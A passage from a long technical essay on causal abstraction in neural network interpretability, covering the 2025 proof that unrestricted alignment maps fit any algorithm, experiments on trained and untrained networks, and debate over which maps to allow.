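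The largest bucket consisted mainly of inputs in which "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was false. On those inputs *o*₅ is the same as *o*₃, so a part of the network that holds only *o*₃ can be mistaken for one that holds the answer. Such a part would pass whenever *o*₃ is true in the source, which is half the time. Otherwise it would pass only if "*o*₁ and *o*₂" has the same value in base and source, which is true in 10 of 16 cases if the comparisons are independent. That gives an expected IIA of 81%, which is consistent with the score.

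The failures outside the bucket then led Li and colleagues to a better algorithm. They made "*o*₁ and *o*₂" a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which revealed *o*₁ as a further part. They concluded that the model follows the formula as written, not the equivalent "(*o*₁ or *o*₃) and (*o*₂ or *o*₃)".

The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model from Google. Each prompt described ten groups of entities, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked about one of them, for instance "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the group's position in the list and then uses that position to find the answer. Only 24% of the pairs were consistent with this hypothesis. The search put prompts about the first three groups and the last one in the good bucket, and prompts about the middle six in the other. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern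 by checking each position by hand.

The condition "the question concerns one of the first three groups or the last" is easy to state, and the inputs it selects have an IIA of 90%. A classifier that uses features from inside the model selects inputs with an IIA of 98%. But a condition that depends on many internal features is harder to state, and a reader learns less from it about which prompts the explanation covers.

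High scores inside a bucket can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues tested whether part of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, represents the language spoken in a city. They used a version of DAS that tries to change one fact about the city without changing others, such as its country or time zone. The IIA on new examples was only 14.3%, but the search found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of around 98%. When both cities share a language, the algorithm predicts that swapping the language will change nothing, so these scores show little more than that the swap does no damage. This is close to the case of a single input. Li and colleagues concluded that the part they had found doesn't represent language in general, because it fails when the two cities have different languages.

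The search selects inputs for which interchange interventions succeed, so a high IIA within a bucket is partly guaranteed. The classifier provides a check because it has to recognize suitable inputs that weren't in the original graph. Readers also need to know how large the bucket is and whether the algorithm's variables take different values within it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the task and candidate algorithm the researcher supplies, and that they tested mostly single-variable algorithms. The method also depends on the supplied inputs. In the puzzle about X₁ and X₂, the only two inputs are interchange-consistent, so the search would put both in one bucket. It would not find the condition "X₁ = X₂" unless someone added an input that violates it.

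## The 2025 proof that unrestricted maps fit any algorithm for a task

With enough test inputs, a researcher can catch a wrong algorithm that passed only because the alignment map had many adjustable weights. More inputs don't help if the map may be any invertible function. In July 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that for every algorithm that solves the task, some such map gives a perfect score, even if the test covers every input and every interchange intervention.

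### The theorem and its assumptions

According to the theorem, any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer. Mathematicians call such a network *injective*.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some state of the layer makes the rest of the network give that output the highest probability, without a tie.
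- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets its own unit, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer has at least one unit left over.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the right answer on every input.

"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm for the task that the network already performs, although the abstract states the result more broadly. An algorithm that gives the wrong output for even one input fails the test when that input serves as both base and source. Putnam's result for systems with inputs and outputs had the same limit.

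### A network with four inputs

The idea behind the proof already works for a tiny network. Its inputs are two bits, *a* and *b*, and it should answer yes if they are equal. Suppose the network has finished the comparison by its middle layer, which has two units:

h₁ = 2*a* + *b*, h₂ = 1 if *a* = *b*, and 0 otherwise

The rest of the network answers yes if h₂ is above 0.5. It ignores h₁, which only records which of the four inputs arrived.

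The algorithm we try to find in this layer copies *a* into a variable *v* and then answers yes if *v* = *b*. This describes the layer incorrectly, because nothing later in the network compares anything with *b*. We can detect the mistake with simple maps. If we match *v* to h₁, a swap never changes the answer, and if we match it to h₂, a swap always carries over the source's answer, so the IIA is 50% in both cases. No rotation reaches 100% either, because every rotation fails with the base 1, 0 and the source 0, 1. The algorithm predicts a yes there, but h₂ is 0 on both inputs, and swapping one rotated coordinate can raise h₂ to at most 0.5.

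An unrestricted map can do better. We let it re-describe each state by a code of two numbers, one in a coordinate for *v* and one in a spare coordinate. Each of the two numbers identifies the whole input:

| Input | State (h₁, h₂) | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 10, 10 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 20, 20 |
| 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 30, 30 |
| 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 40, 40 |

To swap *v*, we take the first number from the source and the second from the base. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible codes. Four of them belong to ordinary inputs, and the other twelve, such as 20, 30, arise only from swaps. For every code we can work out what the algorithm would answer, because the first number tells us the source's *a* and the second tells us the base's *b*:

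| Source | Base 0, 0 | Base 0, 1 | Base 1, 0 | Base 1, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 0, 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1, 0 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 1 | no | yes | no | yes |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the ordinary runs, which the network already gets right. Of the other twelve entries, six are yes and six are no. The map has to turn each of these twelve codes back into a state of the network, and we may choose any state that no input produces. So we number the codes from 4 to 15, and send code *k* to the state (*k*, 1) if its table entry is yes and to (*k*, 0) if it is no. All sixteen codes lead to different states, so we can invert the map, and we can pair off the remaining points of the plane however we like. After every swap, h₂ contains the answer from the table and the network outputs it, so the IIA is 100%.

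Now take a different algorithm, which copies *b* into *v* and answers yes if *v* = *a*. The codes stay the same, but the table becomes:

| Source | Base 0, 0 | Base 0, 1 | Base 1, 0 | Base 1, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0, 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1 | no | no | yes | yes |

The diagonal is the same as before. The twelve entries off the diagonal again include six of each answer, but eight of them have changed. To fit the new algorithm, we change h₂ in the eight corresponding states and leave everything else alone, including the codes of the four inputs and the network's weights.

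There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to fill in the twelve entries, and each defines an algorithm that copies the whole input into *v* and then looks up its answer in the table, with *v* as the row and the input as the column. All 4,096 algorithms are right on all four inputs, and each has a map with an IIA of 100%. The map encodes the algorithm, and the network provides only four distinguishable states and a unit that can produce either answer.

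### From four inputs to infinitely many

Sutter and colleagues use the same trick for any countable set of inputs, with real numbers as codes. For a single layer, their construction goes like this:

1. Give each state that the network can reach without a swap in this layer a code with one real number per unit. Choose the numbers so that no two states share a number in any coordinate. Since there are only countably many such states, the real line has enough numbers.
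2. List the codes that arise only from swaps in this layer. There are countably many of these too.
3. For each of them, work out the algorithm's answer. The code contains enough information, because every coordinate identifies the run it came from.
4. Send the code to an unused state from which the network gives that answer.
5. Leave all other states where they are, except those whose places the new codes have taken. Move these to the places that have become free.

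Step 4 works only if there is always an unused state that leads to the desired answer. By the third condition, at least one state leads to that answer. Suppose the network gives it a probability of 0.6 and the next best answer 0.3. A change of less than 0.15 in the output can't reverse their order, and since the network is continuous, every state close enough to the original one changes the output by less than that. These nearby states form a small ball containing uncountably many points. The ordinary states and the codes already placed include only countably many of them, so an unused state always remains.

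The table grows quickly with the size of the algorithm. With *n* inputs and *m* variables in one layer, there are *n*^(*m*+1) codes, of which only *n* are ordinary. An algorithm for the "same or different" task with both verdicts in the same layer needs 16³ = 4,096 codes, and 4,080 of them arise only from swaps.

If an algorithm has variables in several layers, the construction starts near the input and proceeds one layer at a time. It treats states that result from a swap in an earlier layer as ordinary states in the next one. The unit left over in each layer is essential because a swap may replace the coordinates of any variable but never changes the spare coordinate, which therefore preserves the values of all earlier variables. In a layer with no variables, the map leaves every state unchanged.

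This argument needs more than the second condition as stated. The states that the map creates for earlier swaps must also remain distinct as they pass through later layers. Even if no two inputs share a state, a later layer could still merge two states that no input produces. This gap doesn't affect algorithms whose variables are all in one layer, which is how most experiments with DAS are set up.

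### Do networks keep their inputs apart?

The hand-built network for the "same or different" task violates the second condition. Its first layer keeps only how the bits in each pair differ, so the sixteen inputs produce nine states. Some inputs that share a state differ in whether *a* equals *c*, which the rival algorithm computes first. Any function sends equal states to equal codes, so the rival algorithm fails on this network under every map.

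A network that discards information thus permanently rules out some algorithms, but trained networks seem to discard surprisingly little. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small network that had learned the same task with lists of numbers, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same state. The states did move closer together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the states of inputs with the same two verdicts was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 when the verdicts differed. A map that needs to distinguish inputs with the same verdicts therefore has to magnify tiny differences.

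The paper also gives a proof for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when their weights are still random. Two different states entering a transformer block can come out equal only if the weights satisfy an equation. If we fix all but one suitable weight, the equation has a single solution for that weight, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of taking that value. There are countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that any pair comes out equal is also zero.

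That proof treats the states at all positions in a text together. Sutter and colleagues only conjectured that the state at the last position, from which a language model predicts the next word, identifies the whole text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this three months later and showed that it still holds after training. They treat the squared distance between the last-position states of two texts as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth in a strong sense (*real-analytic*), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The first possibility is ruled out by finding one setting of the weights that separates the two texts, for instance by having the model attend to the first word at which they differ. Gradient descent can't move a set of weights with positive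 volume into a set with zero volume, so a finite number of training steps almost never gives two texts the same state.

The result has exceptions, but someone would have to build them on purpose. For example, if two words in the vocabulary have exactly the same initial vector, the model can't distinguish texts that differ only in those words. The proof also requires activation functions without corners, so it doesn't cover ReLU.

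Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions in real models. They compared the last states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any layer of the six models they tested. Next, they took the ten texts with the closest states, extended each with every vocabulary word in turn, and compared hundreds of billions of pairs, again finding no collisions. They also wrote a program that recovers a text from the states in one layer by trying one word after another. On GPT-2 small, it reconstructed all 100 test texts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds each.

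### Rounding, continuous inputs and unreachable outputs

The proofs treat weights and states as real numbers with infinitely many digits, which no computer can store. A last state in GPT-2 small consists of 768 numbers. If each has 16 bits, there are at most 2^12,288 different states. The model accepts texts of up to 1,024 words or word pieces, and there are more than 2^12,288 texts of length 787 alone, so some texts must share a state. But nobody is likely to come across two texts that share a state by chance, and experiments use only a tiny fraction of all texts.

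Coarser rounding produces collisions that researchers can find. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the states of several Llama and Qwen models and compared them across large sets of texts. No states collided at 8 bits per number, but a few did at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions with 4-bit numbers, but they rounded the weights, which still lets the states take many values. Von Strauss also shows that if the closest two states in a layer of *d* units are a distance *m* apart, rounding to multiples of any number smaller than *m*/√*d* can't make any two states equal.

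Limited precision also affects the codes. A single 16-bit coordinate can distinguish at most 65,536 inputs, so it can't identify every text. But a variable can use more than one coordinate. The DAS experiment on BERT used 256 coordinates, which at 16 bits each would allow 2^4,096 codes. Rounding therefore does little to prevent the construction on a finite test set.

The first condition holds for text, since there are countably many finite strings, and for digital images, whose pixels have a fixed number of possible colors. It doesn't hold for lists of arbitrary real numbers, so the theorem strictly doesn't cover the version of the "same or different" task in Sutter and colleagues' main experiments. With continuous inputs, the ordinary states can fill whole regions of a layer, so the counting argument can't guarantee that enough unused states remain. The conclusion could still be true, and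 on a computer there are only finitely many inputs.

It is less obvious whether every output is reachable. A language model computes a score for each word from its last state and chooses the word with the highest score. Suppose the state is a single number *h* and the scores of three words are −*h*, 0 and *h*. The second word never has the highest score on its own, because one of the others scores higher unless *h* is 0, when all three tie. Real models have far more words than units, so some words might be unreachable in the same way. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work that found that such words are rare in practice.

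The blocks before this last step are no obstacle in most current language models. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, studied blocks that first rescale their input *x* to a standard size, then process it, and finally add the result to *x*:

*g*(*x*) = *f*(LN(*x*)) + *x*

Here LN is the rescaling and *f* is whatever the block computes. Because *f* receives only rescaled inputs, its output is bounded, whereas *x* can be any vector. The paper proves that such a block can produce every possible vector. Without the rescaling and the added *x*, neither the usual attention layers nor simple two-layer networks have this property in general.

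For many tasks, the third condition holds automatically. If an output is the right answer to some input, a network that solves the task already produces it, and the state of each layer on that input leads to it. Both answers to the equality task, yes and no, are therefore reachable as long as there are no ties. The third condition adds a requirement only for algorithms that, after a swap, give an answer that isn't right for any input.

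The condition about room also excludes some algorithms. An algorithm with ten intermediate steps, each depending on the one before, needs ten layers, so a network with three layers can't contain it under this definition. Large language models have dozens of layers, each with thousands of units, while the algorithms researchers propose for them usually have only a few variables.

The theorem applies only if the network is right on every input in the domain. No real network is right on every possible input, but researchers can restrict the domain to the inputs it gets right, as the procedure with buckets did. Trained maps have nevertheless come close to a perfect score on networks that can't do the task at all, so this condition may matter less in practice than in the proof.

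### A map that exists but may be impossible to find

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but gives no formula for it and no way to learn it from examples. The map in the proof need not be continuous, because it may assign very different codes to two nearly identical states. The reversible networks that researchers train as maps are always continuous.

Requiring the map to be continuous does little to rule out algorithms when the test set is finite. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible function can send any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length. So each of the 4,096 algorithms in the example has a smooth map, and the same holds for a thousand inputs or a million. But such a function may have to be extremely contorted, and a map of limited size may be unable to represent it.

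A more serious obstacle is the amount of information the table has to contain. With a thousand inputs and one variable, it has 999,000 entries outside the diagonal. A new input adds another 2,000, which the old entries don't determine. To fill in the table, we also have to know the network's state on every input and what the network would do from a great many states it never enters. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

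A false map will also work on inputs it wasn't trained on if it calculates the table's entries instead of storing each one. In the system that copies four bits and looks up its answer, the map calculated whether *a* equals *b*, and a few operations were enough to cover all the inputs. The simpler the task and the algorithm, the more easily a map can compute the algorithm by itself.

### What Putnam's construction lacked

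Putnam's map for the rock covered a single run, but the map in the 2025 proof covers every input and every combination of sources, including a swap in an earlier layer followed by one in a later layer. If the conditions hold, every counterfactual statement that an interchange intervention can test is true.

The map also gives each variable its own coordinates, much as Chalmers required a separate region for each component of an automaton. But these coordinates are separate only in the new description, because the coordinate for *v* may depend on every unit in the layer, and changing it may change all the units. If we applied Chalmers's condition to the units, it would exclude the map, but it would also exclude the rotation that correctly recovers the two bits in the tilted network for AND.

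The construction most closely resembles Chalmers's false implementation, in which each region of a system records the previous state of every region. Here each coordinate records the whole input. Chalmers could object that his system's records would be impossibly large, but that objection doesn't apply to the map, because one real number can identify any of infinitely many inputs. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct, which language models apparently do without being designed to.

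Putnam's groupings with "or" also appear here, not in the alignment map, which never merges two states, but in the rule that then translates codes into values. In the example, *v* is 0 if the first number of the code is 10 or 20, and 1 if it is 30 or 40. We could have used any other four numbers, so 10 and 20 have nothing in common except that *a* was 0 in both cases.

The formal definition allows such a map. Geiger and colleagues explain that re-describing a causal model with any invertible function gives an exact transformation of it. Any reason to reject the map must therefore come from outside the definition.

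### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. With only linear maps, a wrong algorithm can fail the test, but researchers may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. A rotation can isolate the plane containing the circle, but not the position along the circle. Allowing all invertible maps lets researchers find such variables, but also those of every other algorithm for the task. Between these extremes, more complex maps tend to score higher, and researchers have no accepted principle for deciding how much added complexity a better score justifies.

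*Probing*, an older method in which researchers train a classifier to read a variable from a network's states, had the same difficulty. A simple classifier may miss information, while a complex one may learn to compute the variable itself, and researchers never agreed on how complex the classifier should be. The theorem shows that interventions alone don't solve this problem for causal abstraction, although they are meant to test whether the network uses the information. If the alignment map is flexible enough, it determines which state the network enters after each swap, and therefore what the network appears to do with the swapped variable.

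The proof shows that if we know only that a map is invertible, we can learn little from a perfect IIA beyond the five conditions. It doesn't show that any particular non-linear map is wrong. Researchers need either a reason to expect a certain kind of representation or a further test. Geiger and colleagues look for such a test in how well an explanation predicts new cases.

Later work describes the problem as an "expressivity-identifiability trade-off", where *expressivity* is the range of maps that a method can represent and *identifiability* is its ability to single out the right one. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that more expressive maps make spurious causal pathways easier to find, but still recommends trying them when simpler maps fail, since a variable that a linear search misses may be present in non-linear form. This is a reasonable way to find candidate variables but a much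 weaker way to confirm them, because a flexible enough map can succeed after a linear search has failed whether or not the variable is there.

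## Experiments with trained and untrained networks

The map in the proof may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also tested what ordinary training can find. They compared the identity map, linear maps (orthogonal matrices) and non-linear maps (reversible networks). With the identity map, the search adds neurons to each variable's group one at a time, choosing those that reduce the loss most. With linear and non-linear maps, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap for each variable, and swapping more usually raises the score. A reversible network becomes more powerful with more layers or with more hidden units in the functions it adds.

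### The equality task

The first experiments used the "same or different" task and a network with three layers of 16 units. Each object was a list of four random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so the theorem, which requires countable inputs, doesn't strictly apply. After training, the network gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1,280,000 interchange interventions and measured its IIA on 10,000 new ones. They kept the best of ten runs.

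The experiments used the same three algorithms that Geiger and colleagues tested in 2023. For the two algorithms that compute equalities, linear alignment maps again did much worse in the third layer than in the first. With a ten-layer reversible network as the alignment map, accuracy was close to 100% in every layer of the tested network.

The third layer shows particularly clearly where the extra accuracy comes from. As Sutter and colleagues define the network, only a linear step follows this layer, and the network then chooses the answer with the higher score. Take the score for yes minus the score for no. After a linear map has swapped the first verdict, this difference is a sum of two parts, one from the source and one from the base. Let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the parts from two sources, one whose first pair matches and one whose first pair doesn't. Let *q*₁ and *q*₀ be the parts from two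 bases, with and without a matching second pair. The algorithm requires

*p*₁ + *q*₁ > 0, *p*₀ + *q*₀ > 0, *p*₁ + *q*₀ < 0, *p*₀ + *q*₁ < 0

Adding the first two conditions shows that the sum of all four numbers must be positive, but adding the last two shows that it must be negative. At least one of the four swaps must fail, so if the four cases are equally common, no linear map can exceed 75% accuracy in this layer.

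The linear map's low score is correct, because nothing after the third layer could compare two separate results. When a reversible network used as the map scores nearly 100% at that layer, the map itself must be making the comparison as it translates the swapped coordinates back into a state of the original network.

Accuracy for the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with all three classes of maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reversible network, which couldn't get above 55% even on the 1,280,000 interventions it was trained on. When they trained it on only 1,000 interventions, it got more than 99% of those right. Another possible explanation is that the network being studied had discarded the object, but the Search for inputs with identical states had found none, which is evidence against this.

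A reversible network of this size therefore doesn't fit every algorithm. But its failure to fit the copying algorithm is weak evidence against that algorithm, because a larger map might have succeeded. The score depends partly on how hard an algorithm is for the map to compute, and comparing two verdicts is easier than transferring a whole object from one run to another.

### Networks that run a known algorithm

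We usually don't know which algorithm a trained network runs, so it is hard to tell when a high score is wrong. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks to run an algorithm they had chosen.

The task has six objects in three pairs. The answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. An "and-first" algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and returns yes if either check succeeds. An "or-first" algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether either outer pair matches, and returns yes if both checks succeed.

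To build one of these algorithms into a network, Sutter and colleagues reversed the roles in DAS. They fixed the map as the identity, assigned 12 of the 24 units in the second layer to each variable, and adjusted the network's weights until swaps had the effects that the algorithm predicts. Then they froze the network and tested both algorithms on that layer:

| Network trained to run | Maps | IIA of and-first | IIA of or-first |
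| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| And-first | Identity or linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| And-first | Non-linear | about 100% | nearly 100% |
| Or-first | Identity or linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| Or-first | Non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

The simpler maps identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear maps did not distinguish between the algorithms. This is better evidence than the scores on the equality task, because here we know which answer is wrong. But the test favors the simpler maps, since the training stored each variable in its own group of neurons. A network that learned the task by itself might store its variables less neatly.

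In the and-first network, the non-linear map has to use information that the network doesn't need. For example, both of the and-first algorithm's checks fail whether no pair matches or only the middle pair does, so a network that runs it doesn't need to distinguish these two inputs after those checks. The or-first algorithm, however, allows us to swap in "an outer pair matches" from another input. It then predicts yes for the input with the matching middle pair and no for the other. To get both right, the map has to use a remaining trace of the middle pair and make the network's answer depend on it.

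### Networks that have learned nothing

Sutter and colleagues also tried to find the algorithms in networks whose weights were still random. On the equality task, their most powerful map, a reversible network, reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of an untrained network (best of five runs). Later layers were even easier to match. Simpler maps reached high scores only gradually, as the network learned the task. On the task with three pairs, non-linear maps also often exceeded 80% in untrained networks.

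An untrained network can reach these scores, even though the theorem requires a network that solves the task, because the test draws inputs at random and so almost never uses one as its own source. When it does, the network gives the wrong answer about half the time, whatever the map. In all other cases, the map can determine which state the network enters, and the network only has to output yes for some states and no for others.

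Sutter and colleagues report the network's ordinary accuracy next to the IIA, which is enough to show that an untrained network can't be running the algorithm. But accuracy can't rule out the algorithm for a network that does the task by a different one.

The map can't have reached these scores by memorizing particular objects, because the test inputs were new random numbers. It must have learned something general about comparing two lists. The random network had never learned to compare anything, so this ability came from training the map.

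### Finding the indirect object

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana", the indirect object. The choice is between the two names in the text, so random guessing would be correct half the time.

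If we call the names A and B in order of appearance, the example has the pattern ABBA. If Juana had given the mango to Kristi, the pattern would have been ABAB. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the pattern. It outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. An interchange intervention takes the pattern from a source sentence and keeps the names from the base sentence. If the source has the pattern ABAB, the example should therefore continue with "Kristi".

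For each model, Sutter and colleagues trained maps with two passes over a million interventions in a middle layer, and assigned half of the layer's coordinates to the pattern. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% under non-linear maps when their weights were random.

Non-linear maps could also match the algorithm to the two smaller models after training, although these models never learn the task. The scores were lower than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the states of small models come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes it harder for a map to extract the information it needs.

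They followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training as well. It begins to succeed at the task around step 3,000, but the scores of the maps depended strongly on their depth:

| Map | IIA during the model's training |
| --- | --- |
| Linear | Follows the model's own accuracy fairly closely and is nearly perfect only at the end |
| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
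| Reversible, 4 layers | Similar to 8 layers, but with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every step, including before training |

With eight layers, the test therefore finds the algorithm thousands of steps before the model can do the task. The dip at step 1,000 may occur because the model at that stage mostly predicts common words regardless of context, so its states contain less information about the names and their order.

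The linear map's score rises when the model starts to succeed. Sutter and colleagues lean towards concluding from this that the linear map is the right one, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

The search for a map can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's training loss barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. Anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that no map fits. Sutter and colleagues also repeated the main test on five other training runs of the largest model. In one run, the model never learned the task. In another, they found no good map and suspected that they had trained the map poorly.

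### New sentences and new names

In these experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. A map could therefore learn facts about particular names, such as which states make an untrained model rank "Juana" above "Kristi", and apply them to new sentences containing those names.

To check this, Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the 410-million-parameter model on one set of names and tested them on a completely different set. For the untrained model, they could no longer find a map that worked, even with a reversible network of 16 layers. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100%, and linear maps did reasonably well:

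| Test of the non-linear map | Untrained model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New sentences, familiar names | 100% | 100% |
| New sentences, new names | no working map | 100% |

Sutter and colleagues write in their discussion that the learned map fails on new names, but their detailed results show this failure only for the untrained model. This contrast is more informative than a general failure would be. The trained model seems to represent the order of names in a way that carries over to names not used to train the map, whereas the untrained model's map depended on the names it was trained on.

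The result limits what we can conclude from the perfect scores on untrained language models, which hold for new examples of a familiar kind but disappear when the examples differ in a way that matters to the task. New inputs don't always expose a false match, though. In the equality task, every test object was new, and the map for the untrained network still scored above 80%. The same rule for comparing lists of numbers applies to all lists, so a map can learn it from some lists and apply it to others. An untrained language model has no comparable rule relating the effects of different names on its output.

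Sutter and colleagues also tested only one algorithm on the new names. Their result shows that the trained and untrained models differ, but not whether new names would distinguish the right algorithm from a wrong one in the trained model.

### Untrained networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends untrained networks as a routine control. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard statistical methods, they found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The equivalent test for a neural network is to keep the architecture, randomize the weights, and apply the same interpretability method that was used on the trained network. If the method yields an equally good explanation of the random network,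 its success on the trained one is not evidence of anything the network learned.

This comparison is more demanding than a comparison with chance, because random weights still pass on a good deal of information about the input. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives an example from a different method, which looks for interpretable features in language models. On Qwen 3.5-4B, the method scored 0.80 with trained weights and 0.61 with random weights, where chance is 0.50. The paper attributes the random version's above-chance score to similarities between the vectors for different words, which survive a random transformation. None of the 175 features the method looked for reached the threshold for discovery in the random version.

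By this standard, we learn nothing about the trained Pythia model from the eight-layer map's perfect score on familiar names, because the map scores just as well on the untrained model. On new names, the map scores higher on the trained model than on the untrained one, so it must be using something the model acquired in training.

However, an untrained network doesn't always show how well a false match would do on a trained one. The small Pythia models were easier to match before training than after, so a trained network can score below its control even though the control contains no algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes using partly trained networks, and networks with only some blocks randomized, as controls. For example, a Pythia model from shortly before step 3,000 has learned a lot about language but can't yet find the indirect object. If a map already succeeds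 on that model, its success on later checkpoints can't be due to the ability to do this task.

None of these controls can show which of two algorithms a trained network runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing them "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. For example, with non-linear maps, both the and-first and the or-first algorithm scored close to 100% on the networks with a built-in algorithm. If an untrained network had scored 80%, both algorithms would have beaten that baseline and looked like discoveries.

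## Which maps to allow: linearity, simplicity and prediction on new inputs

Researchers can't use an untrained control to choose between two algorithms that both beat it. To choose, they need a reason to trust some maps more than others. Some philosophers would accept almost any map, so they doubt that researchers need such a reason.

### A circuit that stores the answer

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues set a minimum requirement called "no computation without abstraction". A system carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some invertible re-description of the system. They put no other limit on the re-description, and show how much this allows by comparing two circuits for the "same or different" task.

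The first circuit is the familiar algorithm, which computes B₁ (whether *a* equals *b*) and B₂ (whether *c* equals *d*) and then compares them. The second circuit computes D₁ the same way as B₁, but it computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four bits, and the output copies D₂. The second circuit doesn't use D₁ to compute anything else, and none of its variables holds whether *c* equals *d*.

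We can still re-describe the second circuit as the first:

B₁ = D₁, and B₂ is 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise

The final answer is yes when the two verdicts agree, so the first verdict and the answer together determine the second verdict. The same rule, applied to B₁ and B₂, recovers D₂, so the map is invertible. Take the base 1, 1, 1, 0 and the source 1, 0, 0, 0:

| State | D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
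| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Base with D₁ from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Copying D₁ doesn't affect the answer. Copying B₁ produces the yes the algorithm predicts, but only because the map changes D₂ at the same time. To hold B₁ at 1 for every input, we have to hold D₁ at 1 and replace the function for D₂ with one that only checks whether *c* equals *d*. To hold B₂ at 1, we have to make D₂ copy D₁, which requires a connection the circuit doesn't have.

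All these interventions have the predicted effects, so the second circuit meets the requirement. The requirement can't distinguish the two circuits. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction of one model carries over to any invertible re-description of that model, so each circuit carries out every algorithm that the other does. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people will feel strongly that the second circuit doesn't run the first circuit's algorithm.

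### Control and prediction

Geiger and colleagues nevertheless defend the permissive view. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, a causal explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different, and so how we could control the outcome. The 2025 proof provides this kind of control: for every change to the algorithm's variables, it gives a way to change the network with the same effect, and we can change one variable while leaving the others alone. They are therefore inclined to treat their requirement as sufficient, not just necessary, for carrying out an algorithm. They compare the proof to theorems showing that any agent that behaves well enough must have a certain internal structure. People usually welcome those theorems as discoveries about agents.

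But control is easy to get, because anyone who can write arbitrary states into a layer can already make the network give any of its possible answers. In the second circuit, writing to D₂ is enough. The re-description specifies what to write to make the circuit behave as though it ran the algorithm, but the proof shows how to do this equally well for every rival algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues say one could resist their conclusion because the right manipulations may be too hard to find. They write that Sutter and colleagues found this "strikingly difficult" and could not do it in networks with several layers. The accuracies that Sutter and colleagues report mostly suggest the opposite. Their non-linear maps scored close to 100% in all three layers of the trained equality network and even on untrained language models. The remark fits only a few of their results, such as those for the algorithm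 that copies the first object and for the untrained model with new names. Geiger and colleagues wrote about a month after the proof appeared, so they may have been describing an earlier version of the experiments. In any case, false maps for simple algorithms are often easy to find, so difficulty can't rule them out.

Their more important concession is about prediction. They say that if we cared only about one precisely defined set of inputs and outputs, we could hardly ask for more than control. But usually we have seen only a small sample of a system's behavior and want to predict what it will do next, and the task itself is often open-ended.

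Suppose a child solves the "same or different" task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she uses the algorithm with two separate comparisons, she should also solve it with pairs of arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, we should conclude that the state we labeled "same" represented at most sameness of shapes or faces. The prediction is right only if the new pairs put her mind into the states that our map labels "same" and "different", and we have little reason to expect that if the map is contrived.

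### Predicting when a language model will be right

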